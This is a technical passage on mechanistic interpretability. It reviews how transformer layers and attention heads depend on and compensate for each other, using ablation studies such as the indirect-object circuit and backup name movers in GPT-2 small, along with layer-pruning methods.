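I_ij doesn't show whether one layer uses another's output. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured the dependence itself. Let h be the residual stream entering layer i, and let g_i and g_j be the updates that layers i and j write. What they call the connected component of the two layers is

δ_ij(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

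the difference between what layer j writes after layer i has run and what it would write if layer i were skipped. The same vector results from four runs combined by inclusion–exclusion: the stream after both layers, minus the stream after i alone, minus the stream after j alone, plus the original stream. It is the term that appeared in the two-layer formula at the start. Kim and Lim divide its length by the length of layer j's actual update:

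Û_ij = ‖δ_ij(h)‖ / ‖g_j(h + g_i(h))‖

If layer j writes (4, 3) normally and (4, 0) without layer i, then δ is (0, 3) and Û is 3/5, or 0.6. The ratio is zero if removing layer i doesn't change what layer j writes. It can exceed 1, so it isn't a fraction of the update.

They computed the ratio on Wikipedia text for runs of two to six adjacent layers, using checkpoints the developers saved during training. For three or more layers, the connected component is what remains after subtracting everything that smaller subsets explain.

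| Model | Layers | Pairs, start → end | Triples, start → end | Sets of six, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 0.43 → 0.69 | 0.21 → 0.66 | 0.06 → 1.38 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0.35 → 0.58 | 0.14 → 0.52 | 0.02 → 1.23 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 0.30 → 0.55 | 0.11 → 0.48 | 0.02 → 0.81 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
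| OLMo-1B | 16 | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 32 | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

Pythia's starting values come from random weights. For models without a saved initial state, Kim and Lim used the earliest released checkpoint, which for OLMo came after 4 billion tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, the ratios began to rise after about 2 billion tokens, so OLMo's starting values may already reflect some learning.

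Two layers with random weights still interact, because the second computes its output from an input that the first has changed. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated. Csordás and colleagues point out that normalisation makes every sublayer's output about equally long at initialisation. Suppose each layer adds a random vector of length 1 and the embedding is negligible. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so after i layers the stream has length about √i, and the latest update makes up about 1/√i of it. If the next layer treats all directions alike, Û is also about 1/√i. The geometric mean of this estimate over all neighbouring pairs is 0.39 for 16 layers, 0.33 for 24 and 0.28 for 32, compared with measured values of 0.43, 0.35 and 0.30 in untrained Pythia models. The dependence before training therefore seems to follow from stacking layers on a shared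 stream, and only the increase above that level can count as learned.

Even that rise is hard to interpret. For pairs, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.6 to 2.05. As Kim and Lim acknowledge, the denominator adjusts for the size of the later layer's update but not the earlier one's. So if training makes early updates larger relative to the residual stream, Û rises without any new kind of dependence between layers.

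The growth for sets of six is much larger, between 14-fold and 64-fold. The connected component of six layers adds and subtracts 32 versions of the last layer's update, each computed with a different subset of the earlier layers. If skipping several layers in a row puts the stream in states that don't normally occur, the 32 updates may have little in common and fail to cancel. Unrelated updates of equal length would give a ratio of √32, about 5.7. Values near 1 are well below that, but some of the increase could still come from these unusual states.

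### Cutting the connection

To test whether the connected component matters for predictions, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the stream just after the later layer. For a pair, this leaves

h + g_i(h) + g_j(h)

which is the result of running the two layers in parallel on the same input. Both layers still write something, but the later one no longer has access to the earlier one's update. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place.

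In the Pythia models, removing the connected component of a pair multiplied perplexity by 6.6 to 14.5, while removing the random vector multiplied it by 2.1 to 3.5. The corresponding factors were 218 and 18.6 in OLMo, and 2.3 and 1.2 in Amber. Removing the connected component raised perplexity more than removing the random vector in all 35 combinations of model and set size.

The test shows that later layers use the earlier layers' output. The size of the gap is less informative, because a random vector is a weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it will be nearly perpendicular to the directions that later layers read, so removing almost any real part of a layer's update would do more damage than removing a random vector of equal length. A harder test would remove an equally long part of the update that doesn't depend on the earlier layer. One factor per model also isn't enough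 to tell whether the damage is spread over all depths. In Pythia-410M, the connected components became concentrated in a band of fairly early layers during training.

Kim and Lim compared the connected component with the similarity of the two layers' representations, measured by CKA. The correlation was negative in all seven models, between −0.66 and −0.19, so layers with similar representations tend to depend on each other less. This is compatible with the finding of Su and colleagues that similar layers interact more strongly, because the two comparisons concern different quantities. Two layers that write similar things can replace each other, which makes I_ij positive, even if neither uses what the other wrote.

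Removing two weakly connected layers can still do a lot of damage. In Pythia-1B, layers 1 and 2 had the weakest connected component of any neighbouring pair, but removing both raised perplexity from 30 to 233, because the early layers each contribute a great deal on their own. Removing layers 13 and 14, the most strongly connected pair, raised perplexity only to 91.

### Large in the output, modest in the loss

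In trained models, the connected component of neighbouring layers has 52% to 80% of the length of the later layer's update. Yet the interaction in the loss is only 7% to 21% of the damage from removing two groups together. The two studies used different models, but several other factors probably explain more of this gap.

One difference is that Kim and Lim's values are for adjacent layers, while the interaction share is an average over all pairs of layers, most of which are far apart.

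The two percentages also have different denominators. An update is usually short compared with the stream it joins. If a layer's update is a fifth as long as the stream, a connected component 0.6 times as long as the update changes the stream by only 12% of its length. The later layers and the unembedding receive the whole stream, including that small change.

The direction of a change to the residual stream matters as well as its length. Su and colleagues ranked runs of layers by how much removing and repairing each run would raise the loss. The angle between the stream before and after a run predicted this ranking poorly, with rank correlations between −0.21 and 0.36. A score that weighted the error left by the repair with the gradient of the loss had correlations of 0.53 to 0.86. A large change to the stream may point in a direction that hardly affects the prediction. Length is also never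 negative, so it can't capture how positive and negative effects on the loss cancel between tokens.

The final reason concerns what the later layer does with the earlier one's output. In the refinement example of the previous section, the first block corrects 32 of the initial error of 64 and the second corrects 16. If we skip the first, the second corrects 32. Its output changes by 16, which equals the size of its normal update, so Û is 1. But the interaction of the two blocks is only a third of the joint damage. The second block depends heavily on the first only because the first leaves it less error to correct, and when the first is skipped, the second makes up for part of the missing correction.

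In a chain like the carry in an addition, the later step is useless without the earlier one. Such a chain can have the same Û and a negative I_ij. The length of the connected component can't distinguish the two cases. It would be more informative to measure whether the later layer writes less or more after the earlier one has run. Since the interactions between neighbouring non-critical groups are positive, plain chains can't be the dominant relation between those groups.

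### Early layers and late layers

For neighbouring layers, Csordás and colleagues' measure of a skipped layer's effect is the same ratio as Û, but with a maximum over tokens and prompts instead of an average. For distant layers, their measure also includes effects that travel through the layers in between.

In an experiment on Llama 3.1 70B with ten school mathematics problems, skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly changed what later layers added to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the second half had a much smaller effect on later layers, even though the late layers were about as important for the model's output. The late layers seem to contribute to the current prediction without building much on one another.

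A second version of the experiment skips a layer only for tokens up to some point and measures the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. Late layers therefore compute little that the model reuses at later positions. This agrees with results from the logit lens, a technique that applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to get token predictions. These predictions began to approach the final prediction around the middle of the network, where the influence on other layers also dropped.

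Csordás and colleagues looked for direct connections by subtracting one layer's update from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread further. Most pairs showed little effect, but a few showed a clearly larger one, including some pairs that were far apart. The decay measured by Su and colleagues is an average over pairs, so it is compatible with such isolated long-range connections. Their fits also pool non-critical groups from all depths. If late layers are nearly independent, the positive band should be weaker in the second half of the network, except where the final normalisation and the loss create interactions of their own.

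The split between early and late layers is fairly general. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found it at a similar relative depth in Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning didn't use more of their layers. *From Words to Amino Acids* reports the same weak influence of late layers in most of the seven protein model families studied. ESM3 was the main exception, with its weakest effects among the early layers.

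### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solved problems by composing steps, each step would need the previous step's result, so longer problems should use deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later computation. The score stayed flat across the five difficulty levels of a mathematics benchmark and didn't rise with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. Hu and colleagues similarly found little change in their estimate of useful depth between common-sense questions and competition mathematics. In the 32-billion-parameter base model, the estimate was layer 43 of 64 for the easiest of three tasks and layer 46 for the other two.

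Deeper models also seem to spread similar work over more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 14-billion-parameter one and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found that the part of the loss that depends on depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. They interpret this as many similar layers averaging out each other's errors.

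The evidence on difficulty is weaker than it looks, because both studies average over all the tokens of an answer. Many of those tokens are easy even when the problem is hard, and a model that writes out its working can work through the intermediate steps in the text instead of in its layers. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided this by using family puzzles with one-word answers, where the number of relations in the chain sets the difficulty. For example, the model reads that one person is another's son, that the son has a sister, and so on, and must name the relation between the first and last person.

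In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens showed correct answers to short chains several layers before correct answers to long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also did badly on the task. Curth and colleagues then altered one relation in a story and restored the original residual stream at one position and layer at a time, to see when information about that relation reached the final token. With longer chains, the models generally began moving this information earlier and used more layers to do so. Curth and colleagues call the evidence for pretrained models limited, but it was clearer in models they fine-tuned on the puzzles, especially when the fine-tuning didn't preserve general language ability.

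Similarly, small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics used deeper layers for later steps. The architecture evidently permits sequential computation across layers, but pretraining on ordinary text may do little to make a model rely on it for most tokens.

### What swapping layers tests

Before anyone measured these matrices, researchers mostly studied layers by skipping or swapping them. Csordás and colleagues review this work. In 2024, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models tolerate skipping a layer or swapping adjacent layers, except near the start and end of the network. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU but a larger one on mathematics.

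Garcia ran the replacement test described earlier on all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium. The score is a KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions don't change. Most pairs within layers 3 to 12 scored below 0.10, and they form a visible block in the middle of the matrix of scores. The best pair, layers 4 and 5, scored 0.036. Every pair that included the first or last layer scored above 2.

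Garcia also argues that if two layers can exchange places without harm, the connected component must be small. But exchanging the layers changes the stream by

δ_ij(h) − δ_ji(h)

so tolerance of a swap requires only that the two connected components be nearly equal. Two identical layers can always exchange places, however strongly each responds to the other. The halving blocks of the refinement example are identical, and their Û is 1. A swap test therefore says whether the order of two layers matters. It can't say whether they interact.

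### Estimating the matrix from gradients

Measuring every pair is expensive for large models. Jansen, Rausch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization*, estimate the matrix from the intact model instead. ("Block" here means one transformer layer.) They multiply everything that layer i writes by a dial α_i, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the layer is gone. A Taylor expansion of the loss around the intact model then has a first-order term, with the slope for each dial, and a second-order term with the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. To second order, turning all the dials in a set S from 1 to 0 costs

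c(S) ≈ −Σ ∂L/∂α_i + ½ Σ H_ij

where the first sum runs over the layers in S and the second over all ordered pairs of them, including each layer with itself. Subtracting the single damages from the damage for a pair leaves I_ij ≈ H_ij.

Jansen and colleagues also avoid computing second derivatives by replacing H_ij with the average, over 2,048 text samples, of the product of the two slopes on each sample. They drop the first-order term because keeping it gave worse results. When they removed 12 of the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, accuracy on MMLU was 25% with the term and 72% without it. The resulting score is quadratic, and a solver searches for the set of layers with the lowest score.

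The estimated matrix differs from a measured one partly because its entries describe the effect of small changes in the scale of each component's output, while removing a component reduces that scale to zero. In the earlier example of two heads that each add 2 to a logit margin of 4, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the two scales is 0.071, but the interaction measured by removing both heads is 0.457, more than six times as large.

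The estimated and measured matrices also differ for backup layers, which do nothing until another layer fails. A backup layer's slope is zero on every sample, so its whole row in the estimated matrix is zero. A measured matrix would have a large positive entry for the backup and the layer it replaces. The product of slopes is large when two layers help or harm the same samples, whether or not either could replace the other.

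One advantage of the approximation is that a matrix of averaged products can never give a set of layers a negative score, so the search can't encounter the absurd predictions that ruined the pairwise optimum of Su and colleagues.

The method works well for heavy pruning. With 40 of its 80 layers removed, Llama-3.3-70B scored 77% on MMLU, compared with 54% under a standard method that removes the layers that change their input least. With lighter pruning, the two methods performed about equally. The estimate depends on the text used to compute it. Qwen3-14B with 12 layers removed scored 72% on MMLU when the slopes came from a set of instructions and answers, but 27% when they came from Wikipedia text.

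The lowest score doesn't reliably identify the best set of layers to remove. In Nemotron-3-Nano, an NVIDIA model that mixes several kinds of layer, removing the lowest-scoring pair, layers 8 and 10, cut accuracy on competition mathematics from 89% to 45%. Removing the second-lowest-scoring pair, layers 8 and 45, reduced it only to 86%. Jansen and colleagues therefore treat the low-scoring sets as candidates and test the pruned models before choosing one.

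## Interactions between attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that removing one attention head from a trained translation model usually reduced quality only slightly, while removing many at once reduced it severely. Single removals therefore understated how much the heads mattered together. The most detailed measurements of which heads interact come from one task in GPT-2 small.

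### The indirect-object circuit

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The margin is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) traced this behaviour to a circuit, a set of components that together produce it. The circuit has 26 heads, which they grouped by what each head attends to and what it writes to the residual stream.

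The circuit finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name. Early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this information to the last position, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name movers then attend to the remaining name and raise its logit, while negative name movers lower it. Kevin Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only by removing the name movers and looking for heads that still wrote towards the answer.

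Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the damage from ablating each head alone on 1,000 prompts. They used resample ablation, replacing the head's output with its output on the same sentence with unrelated names, none of them repeated. In the table, L9H6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Function | Margin lost when each head is ablated alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | Pass information about each token to the next position | 0.06, 0.45 |
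| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from a repeated name to its first mention | 0.18, 0.17, 0.54 |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Detect the repetition using the previous-token heads | 1.08, 0.11, 0.38, 0.44 |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Steer later heads away from the repeated name | 0.51, 0.99, 1.21, 0.96 |
| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Copy the remaining name to the output | −0.47, 0.29, 0.38 |
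| Backup name movers | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Write towards the answer without the name movers | −0.36 to 0.34 |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Lower the logit of the remaining name | −1.25, −0.83 |

A negative number means the ablation improved the answer. By these numbers, the name movers hardly matter, and the model would do better without L9H6, even though these three heads write most of the answer. Ablating them does little damage because of what the other heads do when a name mover is missing.

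### Removing the name movers

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues measured the joint damage from removing name movers and backups. They used zero ablation on 96 prompts for each of four random seeds. The intact model had a margin of 2.57 logits.

| Heads removed | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
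| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

Removing the three name movers reduces the margin by 0.28 logits, about a tenth of its value, and removing the eight backups reduces it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads reduces it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the reductions from removing each head alone. The effects are close to additive within each group, so testing the groups separately would not have revealed the interaction between them. That interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72 logits, more than half the joint reduction.

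Removing random sets of heads of the same size had approximately additive effects. Gong and colleagues give no figures for this control. It may also be weak, because removals that do little damage tend to look additive regardless of what the heads compute.

In a plot of the pairwise interactions among the circuit's heads, the name movers and backups form a strong block. The plot groups the heads by their published roles, so the block isn't the result of searching for large entries. But the plot shows only magnitudes, so it doesn't show which pairs in the block are superadditive.

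To see where the compensation comes from, Gong and colleagues added up what each group writes directly towards "Mary" and away from "John".

| Heads | Direct contribution, intact | Direct contribution, name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The model loses 2.52 logits of direct contribution and recovers nearly all of it, which researchers call self-repair. The backups supply 1.11 logits of the recovery, and the 133 heads outside both groups supply 1.17. The backups' direct contribution triples while their output vectors grow by only 15% in length on average, so most of the increase must come from a change in the vectors' direction, with some help from the smaller normalisation factor.

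The backups' response to losing the name movers affects the answer. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they couldn't respond, the margin fell by another 0.57 logits. The backups also respond gradually rather than switching on only when the name movers fail. As the experimenters removed the first, second and third name movers, the average damage from then removing one backup rose from 0.046 to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102. Scaling the name movers down in steps of a quarter produced a similar steady rise.

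### Searching for backups

Gong and colleagues used conditional co-ablation, described earlier, to rank all the other heads by how much their effect grows when the name movers are ablated. They measured the size of an effect as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities, so it covers the whole prediction and not just the two names.

The ranking places a randomly chosen published backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone does so only 60% of the time. The match is weaker at the top of the list. Of the eight published backups, four are among the eight highest-ranked heads and about six are in the top 20.

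The size of the disturbance doesn't explain this. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall effect on the output. When they removed these sets instead, backups outranked other heads only 40% of the time, which is below chance. Depth doesn't explain it either. All the backups are in the last three layers, but the figure was still 91% when backups were compared only with other heads in those layers.

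With the normalisation factors frozen at their original values, the backup heads kept 81% of their growth, and the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. The shared normalisation therefore accounts for about a fifth of the backup heads' growth.

Some heads outside the published list also seem to compensate. Freezing the eight highest-ranked heads, four of which are not published backups, caused a loss of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the published eight. Using only the intact model, Gong and colleagues found five weak name movers, two of which (L11H1 and L11H6) are not on the list. Further tests linked both to the repair.

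### The chain through the S-inhibition heads

In June 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured signed interactions for another part of the circuit. The four S-inhibition heads form 36 pairs with the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads that supply them with information. All 36 interactions are negative, from −0.004 to −0.503 logits, and none of the 95% intervals includes zero. The strongest is between L8H6 and the induction head L5H5. Ablating L5H5 causes a drop of 1.08 logits in the intact model but only 0.58 when L8H6 is also ablated.

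If the two heads formed a perfect chain, L5H5 would be useless without L8H6, and their interaction would be −1.08. The measured value is about half that, probably because the other three S-inhibition heads also use what L5H5 supplies. We can check this by adding up each supplying head's interactions with all four S-inhibition heads.

| Supplier | Damage from ablating it alone | Sum of its four interactions |
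|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| L0H10 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| L2H2 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| L3H0 | 0.54 | −0.45 |
| L4H11 | 0.45 | −0.50 |
| L5H5 | 1.08 | −1.01 |
| L5H8 | 0.11 | −0.22 |
| L5H9 | 0.38 | −0.40 |
| L6H9 | 0.44 | −0.52 |

In a linear network, the interaction of two components is minus the contribution of the paths that run through both. If every path from a supplier to the answer ran through exactly one S-inhibition head, the supplier's interactions with the four S-inhibition heads would add up to minus the damage from ablating the supplier alone. For eight of the nine suppliers, the sum is within 20% of that value. For the ninth, L5H8, the interactions are twice as large as the damage. This is rough evidence that the nine heads affect the answer almost entirely through the four S-inhibition heads. It is only rough because the network is not linear and some paths may pass through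 two S-inhibition heads.

Some of these pairs are far apart, such as L0H10 and L8H6, which interact at −0.060 despite being eight layers apart in a twelve-layer model. The average interaction weakens with distance, and this average can hide such pairs, as it can hide isolated long-range connections between layers.

The replacement prompt determines whether the chain is visible. If the experimenter only swaps the two names, the new prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", still repeats the second name. The early heads therefore encode the same positions as before, and their replacement outputs hardly differ from the originals. All four induction heads, including L5H5, which otherwise ranks second, then drop out of the 26 highest-ranked heads.

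### Negative name movers

The S-inhibition heads also form eight pairs with the two negative name movers, and all eight interactions are positive, from +0.112 to +0.630. Inferring mutual backup from the sign alone makes no sense here, because the S-inhibition heads help the model and the negative name movers reduce its performance.

The harm done by the negative name movers depends on the S-inhibition heads, much as the effect of the S-inhibition heads depends on the heads that supply their input. Removing the negative name mover L10H7 improves the margin by 1.25 logits in the intact model, but by only 0.62 after the S-inhibition head L8H6 is removed. For the other negative name mover, L11H10, the gain falls from 0.83 to 0.41. The interaction is positive because it equals minus the contribution of the paths through both heads, and those paths lower the margin.

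So a chain gives a negative interaction only if its last step helps, and a positive one if its last step does harm. Interpreting an interaction matrix therefore also requires knowing the damage from ablating each head alone, which is negative for both of these heads.

L10H7 also interacts with the name movers, and more strongly. Ablating it helps the model when the name movers are intact, but reduces the margin by 0.27 logits when all three are removed. This change of +1.52 logits is larger than the changes of all eight backups combined in the same study (+1.06), which suggests that L10H7 accounts for much of the repair outside the published backups. Gong and colleagues list copy suppression among the known mechanisms of self-repair. In copy suppression, a head lowers the logit of a token that earlier heads have promoted. If the name movers no longer promote "Mary", such a head has little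 left to suppress, and the margin recovers without any other head replacing the name movers.

### Two kinds of backup

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured the effect of each published backup head with and without the three name movers. The last column gives the original descriptions by Kevin Wang and colleagues.

| Backup | Damage, name movers present | Damage, name movers removed | Interaction | Original description |
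|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.009 | Like a name mover |
| L10H1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.017 | Like a name mover |
| L10H10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.015 | Like a name mover |
| L10H6 | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.097 | Like a name mover |
| L9H7 | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.028 | Attends to the second "John" and writes against it |
| L11H9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.066 | Attends equally to both names |
| L10H2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.260 | Attends equally to both names |
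| L11H2 | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.596 | Attends to the first "John" and writes that name |

The four backup heads that most resemble name movers interact with them least. Three of the four have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are ablated. Over half the total interaction comes from L11H2, which harms the intact model's performance but improves performance once the name movers are ablated.

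L11H2's interaction with L9H9, the strongest name mover, is only +0.008, compared with +0.596 for all three name movers together. Measuring only the pair with L9H9 would have missed the interaction. The difference must come from the other two name movers or from terms involving several heads at once.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Gong and colleagues treat the eight published backup heads as a branch that takes over when the name movers fail. Judging by Vaidyanathan and colleagues' numbers, half of those heads barely respond. The studies used different ablations, which is the obvious possible explanation.

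Ablating one backup head does more damage, on average, when the name movers are also ablated. The increase is 0.056 logits in the zero-ablation study and 0.132 in the resampling study (0.066 excluding L11H2). The resampling study finds at least as much interaction between backups and name movers, so the disagreement is about how that interaction is divided among the heads.

Even that disagreement is smaller than it looks, because eight heads can have a high average rank without all of them responding, and two of the eight usually fall outside the top 20. L10H6, the one backup that Gong and colleagues examine closely, responds in both studies. Its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 logits in their study, and its total effect rises from 0.18 to 0.27 under resampling.

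The two studies also differ in that conditional co-ablation scores changes in the whole prediction, while the interactions in the table above concern only the margin between two names. Gong and colleagues found that less than 1% of each backup's effect lies along that margin. A head such as L10H10 could therefore rank high under conditional co-ablation because its effect on other tokens grows, yet show no interaction in the table.

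Gong and colleagues tested whether the replacement value matters. The probability that a backup head outranked another head was 94% with zero ablation, 97% with the mean, and 96% with either resampling or random noise of matching size, so their ranking doesn't depend on zeroing. But their resampling draws one output from any position of any IOI prompt, usually a position where the next token isn't a name, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the matching position of a sentence with other names. The test also uses ranks based on the whole prediction, so it doesn't show how a single head's margin interaction would change with the replacement value.

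So the difference in ablation may contribute, but the difference in what the studies measure seems a more likely explanation. Measuring the margin interactions of all eight backup heads with both ablations on the same prompts would settle the question. Each ablation would take 18 runs: one with the intact model, one with the name movers removed, and two for each backup head, removing it alone and together with the name movers.

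The original label causes some of the confusion. Kevin Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads because their direct effect exceeded a 2% threshold after the name movers were removed, and they called the choice arbitrary. A head can pass this test even if it already had that direct effect before the removal. If a backup head is one whose total effect grows, L10H2, L11H2 and L10H6 qualify, and L11H9 qualifies weakly. L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10 do not, at least when the effect is measured on the margin.

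### Opposite interactions in one circuit

The damage from ablating each of the circuit's 26 heads alone adds up to 5.66 logits. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 26 together, the margin fell by 4.75 logits. The difference is 0.91, or 19% of the joint damage, so the circuit as a whole looks fairly close to additive. But the 36 pairs between S-inhibition heads and their suppliers contribute −3.49 to the difference, and the 8 pairs with negative name movers contribute +2.62. These large interactions and those of the other pairs and larger groups mostly cancel.

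The circuit also interacts with the 118 heads outside it. Ablating only the outside heads lowers performance by 1.44 logits. Ablating all 144 heads lowers it by 3.68, which is less than ablating the circuit alone. The interaction between the two groups is strongly negative (−2.52) because the outside heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. This happened on 860 of the 1,000 prompts, so the result isn't due to a few unusual sentences.

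### Greater-than: MLPs in the same model

The greater-than measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, used earlier to compare types of ablation, also show how the first four MLPs of GPT-2 small relate to each other. They measured damage as the fall in the average logit of the correct (later) years relative to the other years, over 1,000 prompts.

| Pair | Interaction, mean ablation | Interaction, resample ablation |
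|---|---|---|
| MLP 0 and 1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| MLP 0 and 2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| MLP 0 and 3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| MLP 1 and 2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| MLP 1 and 3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| MLP 2 and 3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien described these MLPs as a chain in which each relies on the earlier ones, except that MLP 2 doesn't rely on MLP 1. A simple chain of helpful steps would have only negative interactions. MLP 0 fits this pattern, but MLP 2 has positive interactions with MLP 1 and MLP 3, so it seems to cover part of the work of each.

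MLP 3 may both use MLP 2's output and do similar work to MLP 2. The dependence would lower the interaction, and the overlap would raise it. The measured +0.134 is the net effect, so a positive entry doesn't rule out that one layer depends on the other.

### Evidence from other models

The most direct evidence that groups of heads matter beyond GPT-2 small comes from ablating communities of heads. Richard Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, predicts from the weights alone which components can pass information to each other. Each pair gets a coupling coefficient

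C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where W is the matrix with which one component writes to the residual stream, R is the matrix with which a later one reads from it, and the bars denote the size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). C is large when the second component reads the directions in which the first writes. For random directions in a stream with d dimensions, C² averages 1/d.

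In GPT-2 small, a standard clustering method divided the heads into five communities of strongly coupled heads. One community of 30 heads contains all five heads that Wang identified as induction heads and two of the three name movers. To test this community's function, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. The fall in loss from the first 128 tokens to the second measures how well the model copies from its context.

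Mean-ablating the whole community destroyed 94.7% of this ability. Ablating only the five induction heads destroyed 60.8%, and ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer destroyed a median of 1.9%. Wang reports that the result holds in six models up to Pythia-2.8B, though in the larger ones the community can include more than half of a layer's heads.

Wang concludes that the 25 other heads, which do little individually, carry redundant machinery, but the results don't establish this. If the damages simply added, 25 heads that each destroyed 1.4% of the copying ability would account for the 34 percentage points between 60.8% and 94.7%. Some of the 25 may also supply the induction heads and so form chains with them. Ablating the 25 heads without the five would be more informative. If that did little damage, the effects of ablating the two groups would be strongly superadditive.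 The experiment does show that a community identified from the weights can contain heads that matter together, but it doesn't show whether pairs of heads interact more strongly within a community than across communities.

Gong and colleagues also tried their method on eight models other than GPT-2, up to Llama-3.1-8B. They removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more chosen by conditional co-ablation. This damaged copying 1.9 to 22 times as much as removing the same four heads and ten random ones. However, in three of the eight models, choosing the ten heads by the damage each causes when removed alone hurt copying even more. The comparison also doesn't subtract that individual damage, so it is evidence that the method finds important heads but only indirect evidence of interactions.

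Individual pairs have been harder to find outside GPT-2 small. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) searched for IOI circuits in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using five pairs of names and allowing at most six components per circuit. Three of the circuits contained both an attention head and an MLP, and Khemais zeroed one of each in all three. This table gives the interaction as a percentage of the summed magnitudes of the two single effects. The interaction share used for layers has a different denominator, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

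| Names | Layers of the pair | Relative interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | MLP before head 9 of layer 25 | 12% |
| Alice and Bob | MLP before head 9 of layer 25 | 33% |
| Sarah and Tom | Head in layer 19, MLP in layer 22 | 7% |

For the first two pairs of names, the joint effect was larger than the sum of the single effects. For Sarah and Tom, it was smaller by 0.117 logits. Khemais found no rule that predicts the sign of this difference, and gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a simple one exists. The sign depends on how the first component's output passes through all the layers in between. Each value comes from a single pair of sentences, and effects in GPT-2 small vary so much between prompts that three values can't show what is typical.

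Another result from the same experiment suggests backups more strongly. For Anna and Mike, restoring the circuit's six components to their correct outputs fully recovered the answer. Zeroing them still left 76% of the difference between the two versions of the sentence. As in an OR gate, the six components were enough to produce the answer, but other parts of the model could produce most of it without them.

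Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative or Competitive?*, used the Harsanyi dividend, the game-theoretic term defined earlier for each set of components, to study combinations of heads. Few combinations had large positive dividends, which they interpret as a sign that most heads don't cooperate. Some had negative dividends, which they call competition. They used these results to adjust the heads of several model families without retraining, and report better performance across 17 benchmarks.

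The sparsity agrees with the expectation that most pairs of heads interact little. The term "competition" needs more care, because two heads that back each other up also have a negative dividend under the usual game-theoretic convention, although neither works against the other. Negative name movers, which oppose the name movers, would be a clearer case of competition.

### One small model

Every signed interaction between two individual attention heads reported above comes from GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, on one task with templated sentences. Even for this task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues list only 52 pairs (the 44 that involve S-inhibition heads and the 8 between L9H9 and the backup heads), while the circuit's 26 heads alone form 325.

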